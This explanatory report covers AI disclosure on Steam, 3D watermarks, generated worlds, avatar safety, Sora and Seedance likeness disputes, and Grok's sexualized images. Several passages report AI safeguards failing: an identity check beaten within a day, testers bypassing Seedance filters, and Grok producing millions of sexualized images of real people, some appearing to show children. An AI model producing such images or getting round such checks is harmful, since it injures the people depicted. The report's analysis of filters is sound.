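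CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) describes a community analysis of 63,600 releases, in which the share declaring AI use rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. The January figure exaggerates the growth because the disclosure rule had only just taken effect. A separate count in fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam* puts the share at about 7% in February 2024, when the first games submitted under the rule came out. Measured from then, the share has grown about sevenfold rather than thirtyfold.

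The writer behind that name is Sulka Haro, who runs the studio Mainframe Industries, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*. In Haro's July scenario, labelled games reached half of all releases in 2027 or 2028. They actually reached half, or came within a tenth of a percentage point of it, in October.

Steam's AI label doesn't measure how much of a game AI made. SteamDB's *AI Content Disclosed* explains that its tag includes games whose developers used AI only for marketing. 松本 (2026) reports in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* that art is the most common use, but a game with one generated painting gets the same label as a game with a whole generated city. Some developers also declare late or not at all. Among AI-labelled games with significant revenue, fragwyz found that 22% got the label after release, many of them around the time of Valve's new wording and one of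 them 20 months late.

### How a 3D object loses its record of origin

A store label describes a whole game, so a player can't learn from it which objects a person modelled. The developer may not know either if some objects came from an online marketplace. A record attached to each object would help, but ordinary production work tends to remove it. The common 3D format glTF has fields for the program that produced a file and for a copyright notice. STL, a format widely used for 3D printing, holds little more than triangles. An artist who converts a model from glTF to STL therefore loses both fields, even with no intent to hide anything.

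A generator can instead hide a watermark in the shape itself. The corner points of a mesh are called vertices, and software can push each one slightly outwards or inwards, following the same kind of secret plus-and-minus pattern as a video watermark:

marked vertex = original vertex + α × pattern × outward direction

Suppose a life-size figure has 10,000 vertices and the mark moves each one by α = 0.1 millimetres, which nobody would notice. To detect the mark, the software measures how far each vertex sits above or below the surface around it, multiplies that distance by the pattern's value at that vertex, and averages the results. If the figure's ordinary bumps measure about one millimetre, the random error in the average is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01 millimetres. The mark is ten times as large as the error, so it is easy to detect.

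This works only while the software can match each vertex to its place in the pattern. Retopology, the artist's clean-up of a generated mesh, replaces all the vertices. The new mesh might have 4,000 vertices in different positions and a different order, so the pluses and minuses cancel and the average drops to about zero. Simplifying a mesh to make it draw faster has the same effect. Engineers can instead put the mark into the object's broad proportions, which survive more editing, but a change there is easier to see.

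The image that colours a mesh can carry an ordinary image watermark until an artist repaints it. Converting Gaussian splats to a mesh discards the splats and any watermark in their positions.

Most artists who destroy a mark this way do so in the course of ordinary work, so we can infer even less from a missing mark in a 3D object than in a video. A log kept by the generator or the marketplace would last longer than a mark in the file. It could record the date and a description of the shape loose enough to match edited copies, though such a description would also produce some false matches between similar chairs.

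### Do players care who made them?

If players care only about the experience, a studio need not tell them how it made a chair. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, calls Valve's AI disclosure requirement for Steam games irresponsible and harmful to developers, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Epic has a commercial interest in the dispute because its store competes with Steam. The composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell say studios should tell players when they use AI.

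The history of games gives the argument some support. Developers have long used procedural generation, in which software builds levels from rules that a designer writes. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) describes how players called the landscapes of *No Man's Sky* repetitive and "soulless" when it came out in 2016 with 18 quintillion generated planets. Its developers kept improving it, and it won a major award for ongoing games in 2025. Players now expect procedural generation in some genres. They encounter it while playing, as a new dungeon each time, whereas they often learn about generative AI from a label or an odd-looking picture.

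Committed players are divided over AI in games. For *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, Carless surveyed about 3,800 of them in June and July 2026. About 43% had no big problem with buying a game that carries an AI label, 26% were neutral and 31% viewed it negatively. Only 17% believed that developers fully disclose their use of AI in pictures and sound. In about half of the 2,100 usable written answers, players accepted AI for some purposes and rejected it for others. Players most often accepted it for coding, yet 56% wanted developers to disclose AI coding tools, which Valve had just stopped asking about.

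People's purchases may differ from their survey answers, and games with the AI label get less attention. fragwyz found that labeled games reach 100 reviews, a sign of roughly 3,000 sales, at about 55% of the rate of other games released in the same month. The market analyst Ross Burton studied 9,879 games from 2025 and concluded that "AI stigma" can cut a game's reviews by about 53%, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*.

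Both results could also arise if players ignored the label, because a developer with little time or money is more likely both to generate the art and to release a weak game. In Haro's data, 72% of unsuccessful AI-labelled games mentioned generated art, compared with 57% of successful ones. The successful games were three times as likely to mention AI voices and translation, and their disclosures were longer and more careful.

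Bazzaz and Cooper compared 166,745 reviews of AI-labelled games with 341,447 reviews of games tagged for procedural generation. The AI-labelled games had lower recommendation rates, but this may not be due to AI, because the two groups also differed in other ways. The AI-labelled games were cheaper on average ($10.23 against $14.70) and more than twice as likely to be casual games. Their typical reviewer had played for 148 minutes, against 370 for the other group. Bazzaz and Cooper also read 600 reviews that mentioned AI, a sample they deliberately weighted towards unfavourable ones. In these, players took generative AI as a sign that the developer had invested little in the game.

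Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for words linked to complaints about AI. The words appeared at a rate of 22.3% for games labelled as using AI and 17.2% for the rest. The uncertainty range for the difference is wide, from 3 points lower to 13 points higher for labelled games, because only 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews to count. The words included "lazy" and "soulless", which players also use about games made without AI.

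*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found that AI-labelled games' review scores were 11.9 points lower than those of a control group. A gap at least that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. But the comparison is misleading because the control group consisted of unusually well-liked games, all scoring above 80%, with a median of 97.8%. The paper therefore does not attribute the gap to AI.

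Disclosing the use of AI hasn't prevented games from succeeding. At Steam Next Fest, a festival of free demos, 550 of the 4,382 demos (12.5%) disclosed AI use, according to Naavik's *Steam Next Fest's AI Problems*. So did six of the 25 games that gained most on players' wishlists, about twice the overall share, although with so few games this could be luck. Players directed most of their anger at developers who had hidden their use of AI.

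Nearly a third of committed players say they care about origin, and many object to concealment, so the claim that players don't care is too strong. It is unknown how much the label itself reduces sales. Games that added the label after release offer a better test than these comparisons, because an economist could compare one game's sales before and after the label appeared. A store could also show the label to a random half of its visitors, but it would be withholding information it has promised to give the other half.

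### Is the place real?

Players who don't mind a generated chair may still want to know whether a historical scene is accurate. One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4 describes a crowded rural Japanese railway station in the 1980s. Google chose the example, so it doesn't show what users typically ask for, but a teacher or a museum might make a similar request. The prompt specifies a long, deep-red local train, an inspector in a dark navy uniform, cedar forests and summer haze, and the model has to supply every other detail.

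| Part of the scene | Where it comes from | What somebody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Red train, navy uniform, crowd, forest | The prompt | Whether these fit a particular line and year |
| Roof, benches, carriage windows, clothes | Patterns in the training data | Only how typical they are, since no station is named |
| Station sign and timetable | Often illegible unless the prompt gives the words | Nothing until somebody supplies a real name |
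| Passengers' faces and voices | The model's invention | Nothing, because these people never existed |

The platform scene could be wrong even if every item in it were plausible. Japan's national railway was split into the regional JR companies in April 1987, so a JR badge on a carriage would be a mistake in a scene set in 1982. The prompt gives the date only as "1980s", so the model could mix objects from before and after the split. The prompt also excludes empty platforms and sparse crowds, but in that decade the railway was closing or handing over dozens of rural lines that had too few passengers. Some country stations were busy on some days, but a pupil who took this one as typical would be misled about rural Japan.

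The film grain and "authentic" documentary look that the prompt requests make the scene resemble a record without adding any information about the past.

A virtual world generated from a real photograph can still contain invented scenery that viewers may not recognise as invented. In Starling Lab's *Walking Around Inside a Photograph with Google DeepMind Genie 3* (2026), a writer gave the earlier Genie 3 one of Dorothea Lange's photographs of migrant workers in the 1930s Dust Bowl. Within seconds the writer could walk towards a shack and turn round to see a landscape that Lange never photographed. The scene was convincing for about thirty seconds before textures softened and shapes became less definite. Nothing marked which parts came from Lange's picture and which the model had invented, and the writer could tell them apart only by knowing the original.

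*NAMVIS* (Khafizov, Statsenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single photograph fits infinitely many 3D scenes, so a model that builds a world from one photograph must invent part of it. A better model could make that part look more convincing but could not make it true. Many photographs of the same place narrow the possibilities, so a scene of Gaussian splats built from dozens of them records that place far better. The Context's *Genie Meets Street View* (2026) reports that Project Genie can now start from Google's street photographs, at first only of places in the United States. A user who starts at a real street corner may reasonably assume that the next corner is real too, but Google says that Genie 4 can't reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy.

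Museums have long filled gaps in the evidence with guesses. A model-maker who has to guess the shape of a station roof can say which photograph suggested it, and the museum can label it as a guess in the caption. Nobody can explain in this way why Genie gave a roof its shape. A museum could honestly present a generated scene as an impression of the period, or it could build a named station from dated photographs and leave the undocumented parts plain grey.

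In a classroom, the invented details could become the lesson if pupils had to find the errors and explain how they knew. News reports have much less room for invention. To show a station accident, the generator would have to invent where people stood and how fast the train was moving, which are the facts in dispute. Captioning the scene an "illustration" may not undo the impression, since many viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments kept relying on a video after being warned that it was fake.

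### Who is behind the avatar?

Visitors can check a virtual station against photographs, but they usually have only an avatar's appearance and behaviour to tell them who is speaking. In the avatar systems that Zielonka and colleagues describe, the person depicted, a thief or a program can animate the same face. Copying a person's characteristic behaviour is an unsolved research problem, so a friend might notice that the gestures or jokes are wrong, but a stranger would not.

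There is little direct evidence on photorealistic avatars in social worlds, but older experiments suggest that a character's behaviour, as well as its appearance, affects trust. In a 2005 study by the Stanford researchers Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee, students in virtual reality listened to an argument from a computer-controlled character. The character either copied the student's own head movements after a four-second delay or replayed those of another participant. Students found the copying character more persuasive, and few noticed the copying. The experiment was small and its character was crude by present standards, so it can't show how a realistic one would affect people. However, headsets already track head movements, so a company could use this technique on every visitor at once.

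Popular games already include AI characters that talk. In May 2025, Epic Games added an AI Darth Vader to *Fortnite* that talked with players in a generated version of the late James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's approval. Players soon got the character to swear, which Epic had not intended, and the company quickly adjusted the system. Nobody mistook Vader for a human player, but when an AI character looks like another player, people may also wonder whether a human controls it.

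This matters most for children, who make up much of the audience for Roblox's user-made games. Adults have long pretended to be children online, and cartoon avatars already hide a person's age. Voice has been one of the better clues to age, but voice generators now remove it. In January 2026 Roblox began to require an age check, usually by a scan of the user's face, before people could chat. It limits most conversations to people of similar ages. The check estimates the age of whoever is in front of the camera, but someone else may use the account later.

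Because a person's movements drive these avatars, the platform could run a stronger check by comparing that person's face with the photographs used to make the avatar, both at the start and during use. This proposal would require the company to process a great deal of facial data, some of it from children, and to make an exception for people who use an invented face for their own safety.

The same platforms let users generate content. Roblox released Cube, a model that turns text into meshes, in March 2025, and Meta added tools for generating meshes, textures, sounds and code to its Horizon Worlds editor that year. Both companies apply the same conduct rules to generated objects as to anything else users upload. This works much better for a generated car, which a moderator can inspect before or after somebody reports it, than for characters and scenes generated live, where the offending words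 or images may exist for only a few seconds.

Google restricts Project Genie to adults, but children's exposure to Genie 4 will depend partly on the age limits set by outside developers who build it into their products. Valve's demand for guardrails would cover a game built on Genie 4 and sold on Steam. Developers' answers to Valve's survey also produce age ratings for several countries, so a developer who uses a model to generate scenes has to account for content that doesn't exist yet.

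### Do two visitors see the same world?

In an ordinary online game, a server stores the position of every wall, and each player's device draws the wall from that player's angle. Even a game that generates its levels procedurally can usually rebuild a level from the same starting number. Google's world model Genie stores no walls. WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation* compares Genie 3's scenes to interactive video. Genie never generates the parts of a scene that the user doesn't turn towards. Starling Lab describes such scenes as different in every session.

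Visitors to a generated world can't check one another's accounts. If a teenager reports that a character in an ordinary game made a sexual remark, a moderator can open the level and read the character's script. A generated world has no such script, and a second visit with the same prompt may produce a polite character, so the moderator can't tell a false report from a true one. Reviewers and parents have a similar problem, because the child will see a different scene from the one they tested.

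Logging could restore much of this. The smallest useful log would hold the prompt and any starting image, the exact version of the model, the random numbers it started from and every user action. At 24 actions a second, a one-minute session has 1,440 entries, or about 14 kilobytes if each takes ten bytes. For Genie 4, the log would also have to include the instructions from the language model that directs events. An investigator could then rerun the scene. However, the result may not match the original, because small differences in how chips round numbers can grow from frame to frame, and the company may have retired the model by then.

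A recording avoids that risk. At five megabits a second, a one-minute video takes about 37.5 megabytes, so a million sessions of that length would take 37.5 terabytes, which is modest for a large company. If the company stored a hash of each recording when the session ended, any later change to the video would be detectable. Project Genie already lets users download a video of their session, but if only the user has the file, a moderator has nothing to compare it with. The recording would also show where each visitor looked and what they said, so a platform that kept it would need to delete it soon and strictly limit who can see it, particularly when the visitor is a child.

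Recordings would let people compare what they saw but would not put them in the same place. Google still lists complex interaction between users in shared environments among Genie 4's research problems. Developers may eventually solve this by having one model keep a common record of the scene and generate a matching view for each visitor. They could also use a generator only to build a stored world like Marble's, which everyone then enters. Until one approach works at scale, a museum that wants a school class to discuss the same station should give them a stored 3D scene.

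## What happened when video apps could imitate famous people?

Epic Games put an AI-generated version of James Earl Jones's voice into *Fortnite* with his family's permission. Within the next nine months, OpenAI's Sora 2 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 let the public make realistic clips of famous people without permission. Both companies tightened their safeguards after estates, an actors' union, talent agencies and film studios objected.

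### Sora's rule for the living

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a phone app called Sora, at first by invitation only. The app looked much like TikTok, with a feed of short videos that users could comment on and remix, but every video was AI-generated.

The main novelty of OpenAI's Sora app was the "cameo". A user recorded a short video of themselves turning their head and reading out numbers. OpenAI used it to check that a live person was in front of the camera and to store their face and voice. The user could then appear in any scene they described. They chose who else could use their likeness (nobody, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone), and could later withdraw permission and delete clips that other people had made with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his own cameo to everyone, and users soon made videos of him stealing graphics cards from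 a shop. OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters" because Cameo, a company that sells video greetings from celebrities, sued over the name.

Under OpenAI's stated rule, living people had to opt in before others could use their likeness. The rule for fictional characters was looser. At launch, studios had to ask for theirs to be left out, but within days Altman promised them a rule closer to opt-in.

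### The exception for the dead

The opt-in rule did not cover what OpenAI called historical figures. Users generated clips of Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. They also showed others, including Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers, doing outlandish things (AP, 2026). Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her generated videos of her father, Robin Williams, who died in 2014.

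On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced a pause on videos of him. OpenAI said that there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have a say. It let representatives of people who had recently died ask for them to be excluded. Under this opt-out rule, a family has to learn that the clips exist, show that it speaks for the dead person, and make the request. King's estate had long managed his image, but most families of dead public figures have no such organisation.

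The free speech argument also does little to justify the exception. It is strongest for depicting people who hold power now, such as government ministers and company heads, but users needed permission to depict them. For the first 16 days, any user could depict King, who could no longer respond.

### Cranston and the joint statement

The opt-in rule for living people failed too. During the invitation-only launch, users generated the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not opted in. Cranston told his union, SAG-AFTRA, which represents American screen actors. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that, according to the union, OpenAI apologised.

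On 20 October, 20 days after the release, Cranston, the union, OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces. In it, OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails. It promised that all artists, performers and individuals would have the right to decide whether and how anyone could simulate them, and that it would respond "expeditiously" to complaints. All the parties backed the NO FAKES bill, a proposed American law against unauthorised replicas.

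The statement calls this a "new framework", but the opt-in policy had existed from the start, and OpenAI had only promised to enforce it better. The statement doesn't explain how anyone could check whether enforcement had improved, set a deadline for answering complaints, or name an outside tester. It offers no remedy to people whose likenesses are still used without their consent. It calls compensation a foundation of a sustainable industry but mentions no payment to Cranston. It also doesn't cover people who have died.

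### Early tests

Outside testing in Sora's first weeks suggests that enforcement had a lot of room to improve. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims and got videos for 16 of them (80%), including one that showed an election official in Moldova destroying ballots. With only 20 requests, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The test also measured false news rather than copied faces, so a filter that blocked every celebrity could still have scored badly on it.

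Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, tested the cameo feature and said it got past the identity check within 24 hours of the release. The test shows that the check could fail but not how often, and the company benefits when customers worry about such failures. OpenAI gave no figure in the joint statement. No public measurement from those weeks shows what share of attempts to copy a living celebrity succeeded, before or after the guardrails changed.

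### The Disney licence and the end of Sora

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, the deal would let fans make short videos with over 200 Disney characters, including some from Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars films, but only cartoon figures, creatures and characters who wear masks. This restriction avoided the likeness problem, because Disney owns Darth Vader's mask but not the faces of the actors in its films. When Gizmodo tried the app in February, Disney characters still appeared to be blocked.

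The licence never took effect on any scale. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app". The company's short message gave no reason, according to AP. Disney replied that OpenAI was leaving video generation and shifting its priorities elsewhere.

Cost is one likely reason. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that the app's clips cost OpenAI about $15 million a day, assuming users made roughly 11 million ten-second clips a day at about $1.30 each. Both figures are rough, and the number of clips looks high for an app that had been public for only weeks. But Bill Peebles, who led Sora, had called the economics completely unsustainable in October, when users could make 30 clips a day for free.

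Use was falling as well. Downloads had dropped 45% by January, according to The Next Web (2026). Downloads count new users, so they can fall while existing users stay, and most apps lose some momentum after a heavily publicised launch. A fall in use would also have reduced the computing bill. The two reasons are consistent only if the clips brought in too little money or attention to justify using chips that OpenAI could have used for other products.

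Competition alone probably mattered less. Seedance 2.0 had come out six weeks earlier, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 and Seedance 2.0 led Artificial Analysis's rankings that spring. Cheaper and better rivals made it harder for OpenAI to charge enough to cover its costs.

Cost and weak demand together best explain why OpenAI closed the app, though the company has not confirmed this. Critics of the app would prefer to blame misuse, but the timing counts against that explanation. The loudest protests came in October, and OpenAI responded by adding filters and, two months later, signing a large licence. Misuse may still have contributed indirectly, since the filters cost money and annoyed users.

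### Tom Cruise fights Brad Pitt

On 11 February 2026, the Irish director Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop in a ruined city. Neither actor had taken part. "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," Robinson wrote, as quoted by Information Age. He didn't mention in that sentence how many attempts he made. Rhett Reese, who co-wrote *Deadpool*, responded, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." The clip drew 1.7 million views on X, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*.

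Information Age also describes a Seedance clip in which Cranston appears again, as Walter White, his character in *Breaking Bad*. Less than four months had passed since the joint statement, which bound only OpenAI.

Hollywood reacted within a day. Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the major studios' trade body, accused Seedance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale". Disney sent a legal demand on 13 February, and its lawyer David Singer called the tool a "virtual smash-and-grab", according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters*. On 16 February ByteDance said it was taking steps to "strengthen current safeguards", according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026).

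The studios weren't satisfied, and on 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance its own cease-and-desist letter. According to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026), it was the association's first to a major AI firm. By then Paramount Skydance, Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and Sony had also written to ByteDance. The MPA said it needed "far more than general statements" and gave the company a week to list in writing what it had done.

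The model stayed online during the dispute. According to a timeline from Atlas Cloud (2026), which sells access to Seedance, the Chinese service ran without interruption from 12 February. The timeline shows that CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, added the model abroad in stages from late March, reaching the United States last, on 7 April. Atlas Cloud has an interest in telling customers that the model is secure, but the order of the countries suggests that ByteDance took American legal risk seriously. The versions for foreign users had visible and hidden marks and new filters, and CapCut refused uploads that showed real faces. The Next Web noted that testers had reported getting round some of the safeguards. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* leaves open whether the same protection applied when people reached the model through other companies.

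### The August agreement

On 17 August 2026, six months after the clip, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of shared intentions. VideoAge International reports that it covers the video model Seedance and the image model Seedream on TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina and other services. *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) traces the memorandum back to the February letter. ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, promised "meaningful protections for rightsholders", according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026).

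Neither ByteDance nor the MPA has published the safeguards. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that outsiders therefore can't assess them and that ByteDance could quietly loosen them. The article also distinguishes the MPA's complaint that Seedance produced recognisable characters and stars on request from its complaint that ByteDance had trained the model on studio films without permission. The agreement mostly addresses the first complaint. It is not a licence, so the studios are apparently not being paid for the films the model may have learned from.

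Actors got less from the agreement between ByteDance and the Hollywood studios than the headlines imply. *Как Голливуд заставил создателей TikTok защищать лица Брэда Питта и Тома Круза*, a report on the Russian film site Фильм Про, describes a truce in which ByteDance filters the biggest stars' faces and the studios stop their legal attacks. But in the two sides' public statements, Rivkin talks about copyright and Rogovin about intellectual property and rightsholders. Copyright covers a film and its characters, but not a person's face. A filter built to the studios' wishes could block a clip of Cruise in a *Mission: Impossible* scene but allow one of him selling vitamins. The actors' union was among the first to condemn ByteDance's Seedance, but it is not a party to the agreement.

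The main public evidence that the new safeguards work is a test that outsiders cannot evaluate. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* relays a report by the trade publication Deadline that "research" had found that Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July, blocked attempts to copy Hollywood material. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* repeats the finding. Neither article says who ran the test, how they ran it, how many requests they made, or what share failed. The result is plausible, since requests naming Cruise and Pitt were the obvious ones to block first after February. A more informative test would need to put the same requests to Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, repeat each one several times, include less famous actors, and add harmless requests to see how many the filter wrongly refused.

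### How the filters work

Companies usually combine several kinds of safeguard, and each kind both misses some imitations and blocks some legitimate work.

The safeguard that takes the least computing power is checking the prompt before the model generates anything. Software compares the words with a list of protected names, and a language model may judge the request as a whole. These checks miss requests that don't indicate whom the user means. They also block a teacher who wants a clip about a president, or an ordinary person who shares Tom Cruise's name.

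The next check covers uploaded pictures and videos, which matter more as models accept more of them. Seedance 2.5 takes up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips for a single generation, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). A face-matching system turns each face into a list of perhaps 512 numbers, arranged so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then calculates how closely the uploaded face, u, matches each protected face, v:

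similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

A value near 1 means the two lists are nearly proportional, and the system reports a match when the value is above a threshold the company chooses. A low threshold blocks lookalikes and relatives, while a high one lets through real pictures of the star taken in poor light or at an odd angle.

False matches multiply with the length of the list. If the system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, the chance that an innocent face matches somebody on a list of N people is

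1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

A blocklist of 10,000 celebrities would wrongly block about 1% of faces that aren't on it, which a company might accept. If the list held 100 million ordinary people, each face not on it would still match about 100 strangers on average, and the filter would block practically everyone. A blocklist can therefore protect film stars but not the general public. An opt-in check like Sora's cameo avoids this problem because it compares a face only with the account holder's own recording.

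Companies can also check the finished clip by looking for protected faces in a sample of its frames and protected voices in its audio. This catches likenesses that no one asked for by name, but only after the company has paid to generate the clip. A face that merely resembles a star is the hardest case to judge, since reasonable people might disagree about whether it is Pitt's.

User reports come last and can catch what every automatic check missed, but only after somebody has seen the clip. By then, others may have copied it elsewhere. People can also report a clip just because they dislike what it says.

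Using several checks together reduces misses but adds false alarms. If three checks each missed 20% of forbidden requests for imitations and wrongly refused 2% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 0.8% of the forbidden requests but refuse about 5.9% of the legitimate ones. On 11 million requests a day, the volume that Forbes assumed for Sora, with 1% of them forbidden, about 880 forbidden requests would get through and about 640,000 legitimate ones would be refused. Real checks tend to make the same mistakes, so more forbidden requests would get through than in this example.

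404 Media reported a wave of angry posts from Sora users when OpenAI tightened the app's filters in October 2025, including one that called the app boring and useless. Many of these users wanted to make copyrighted characters, which the filters were meant to block, so their anger is poor evidence of how often the filters made mistakes. CapCut's ban on real faces, however, clearly stops legitimate uses. It blocks people trying to copy a star, but also an actor who wants to use their own face and a daughter who wants to animate a photograph of her late mother.

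### Parody, fan work and comment

The case against strict safeguards is that imitation without permission is an old and useful form of speech. Impressionists, puppet shows and cartoonists have never asked politicians for consent, and politicians who could refuse would block the sharpest jokes first. Until video generators arrived, amateur satirists could not afford a convincing likeness. An opt-in rule takes that ability away from them, while television networks can still imitate politicians using actors and make-up. Strict safeguards also restrict fans, who have long written and drawn stories that bring favourite characters together. *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026) describes Seedance clips that include a fight between Luffy and Goku, the heroes of two different Japanese comics. Such a clip is unlikely to stop fans from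 buying tickets to either series' next film.

The argument holds for much of what people made, arguably including Robinson's clip, which openly credited the program that produced it. It is weaker for a realistic likeness than for a drawing. A cartoon of a minister is still visibly a cartoon after someone reposts it, but a realistic clip may lose its label, and many viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments kept relying on a fake after a warning. The monkey noises in the King clips also made no discernible comment on King. And a clip of an actor acting gives away the performance that the actor sells.

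A company could allow more legitimate work by permitting caricature that nobody could mistake for real footage, or by treating people in office differently from performers and private citizens. Its filters would still have trouble identifying a clip's purpose. The same clip of a finance minister in prison clothes, made from the same prompt, could be a joke about a budget or a false report of an arrest, depending on its caption and audience, which the generator never sees. Reviewers can consider both after a complaint, but a company that refuses the prompt has to decide without that information.

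### Who could force a change

The companies answered some objectors within days and made others wait months.

| Case | Who objected | First response | Written commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| King in Sora | His estate | Pause after 16 days | Exclusion on request for some dead people |
| Cranston in Sora | Actor, union, agencies | Stronger filters within 20 days | Joint statement after 20 days |
| Stars and characters in Seedance | Studios, their trade body, the union | Promise after 4 days | Agreement with studios after six months |

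OpenAI gave way faster partly because it is an American company that wanted Hollywood's goodwill, and it signed the Disney licence within two months of the joint statement. In February 2026, *When Pitt Fought Cruise* (Barmack, 2026) argued that the studios could barely hit back at ByteDance. That was mostly right about their legal power, since the agreement they did get doesn't stop ByteDance from improving or selling the model. But the studios had commercial power because ByteDance wanted them as customers. The Decoder's *Hollywood wants Seedance banned and reportedly also wants to keep using it* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that ByteDance demonstrated Seedance in Santa Monica, advertised 100 American jobs and discussed paying for AI-generated films. Some studio staff already wanted the tool, and Joel Kuwahara, a *Simpsons* animation producer, told the newspaper that many studios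 tolerated it on a "don't ask, don't tell" basis.

marsmag's *Seedance 2.0 and the New AI Hollywood Playbook* calls the pattern launch first and negotiate later, with the imitations serving as marketing. The order of events fits this in both cases, though it would look the same if the companies had simply tested their filters badly. Either way, famous people bore the cost of the delay, and the clips made in the meantime did not disappear when the rules changed.

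A person with no union, agency or studio could also have complained to OpenAI, and the joint statement promised "individuals" the same right as performers. But they would have had to find the clip, which Cranston's fame made easy in his case. Nobody would have negotiated on their behalf, and a reporter would have had little reason to call. A filter could have protected them only if it could recognize their face, and a blocklist of ordinary people fails for the reasons already given. The safeguards that protect everyone equally, such as CapCut's refusal of all real faces, also block the most legitimate work. They work only inside the apps that adopt them and do nothing about open-weights models.

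## How are private people harmed by copies of their likeness?

Copies of private people's likenesses harm them mainly through fabricated sexual images and fraud. Researchers have measured the sexual images much better than the fraud, partly because one company's chatbot made such images in public.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can address Grok in a thread and get a public reply. On 29 December 2025, according to Newswav, X gave users a feature that altered real photographs, and many used it to make the people in them appear undressed. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before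 Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

Sexual deepfakes were already common on specialist sites, but their makers needed one service to produce a picture and another to spread it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that Grok did both in a single public reply. The reply could appear directly under a photograph the victim had posted.

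The research group AI Forensics, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, Conger and colleagues, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, each independently counted or estimated Grok's sexualized images. AI Forensics published its count in Bouchaud (2026), *Grok Unleashed*. Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026), and the Center drew a random sample (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

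| Count | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Oh | One day in early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to about 8 January | 65% sexualised, or 3 million images |

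The percentages differ largely because the definitions differ. The Times counted only pictures of women, using one AI model to find them and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by eye. The Center included men and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. None of the four could check consent, so some of these pictures may show willing users or invented people. All four counted images rather than victims, so ten pictures of one woman count as ten.

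In its sample, the Center found 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the difficulty of judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics estimated that 2% of the people shown looked 18 or younger, about four times the Center's 0.5%. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to judge ages, included 18-year-olds and, unlike the Center, did not limit its count to sexualised images.

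### After X limited the feature

X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it said that Grok's account would no longer make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could keep making sexual images in private.

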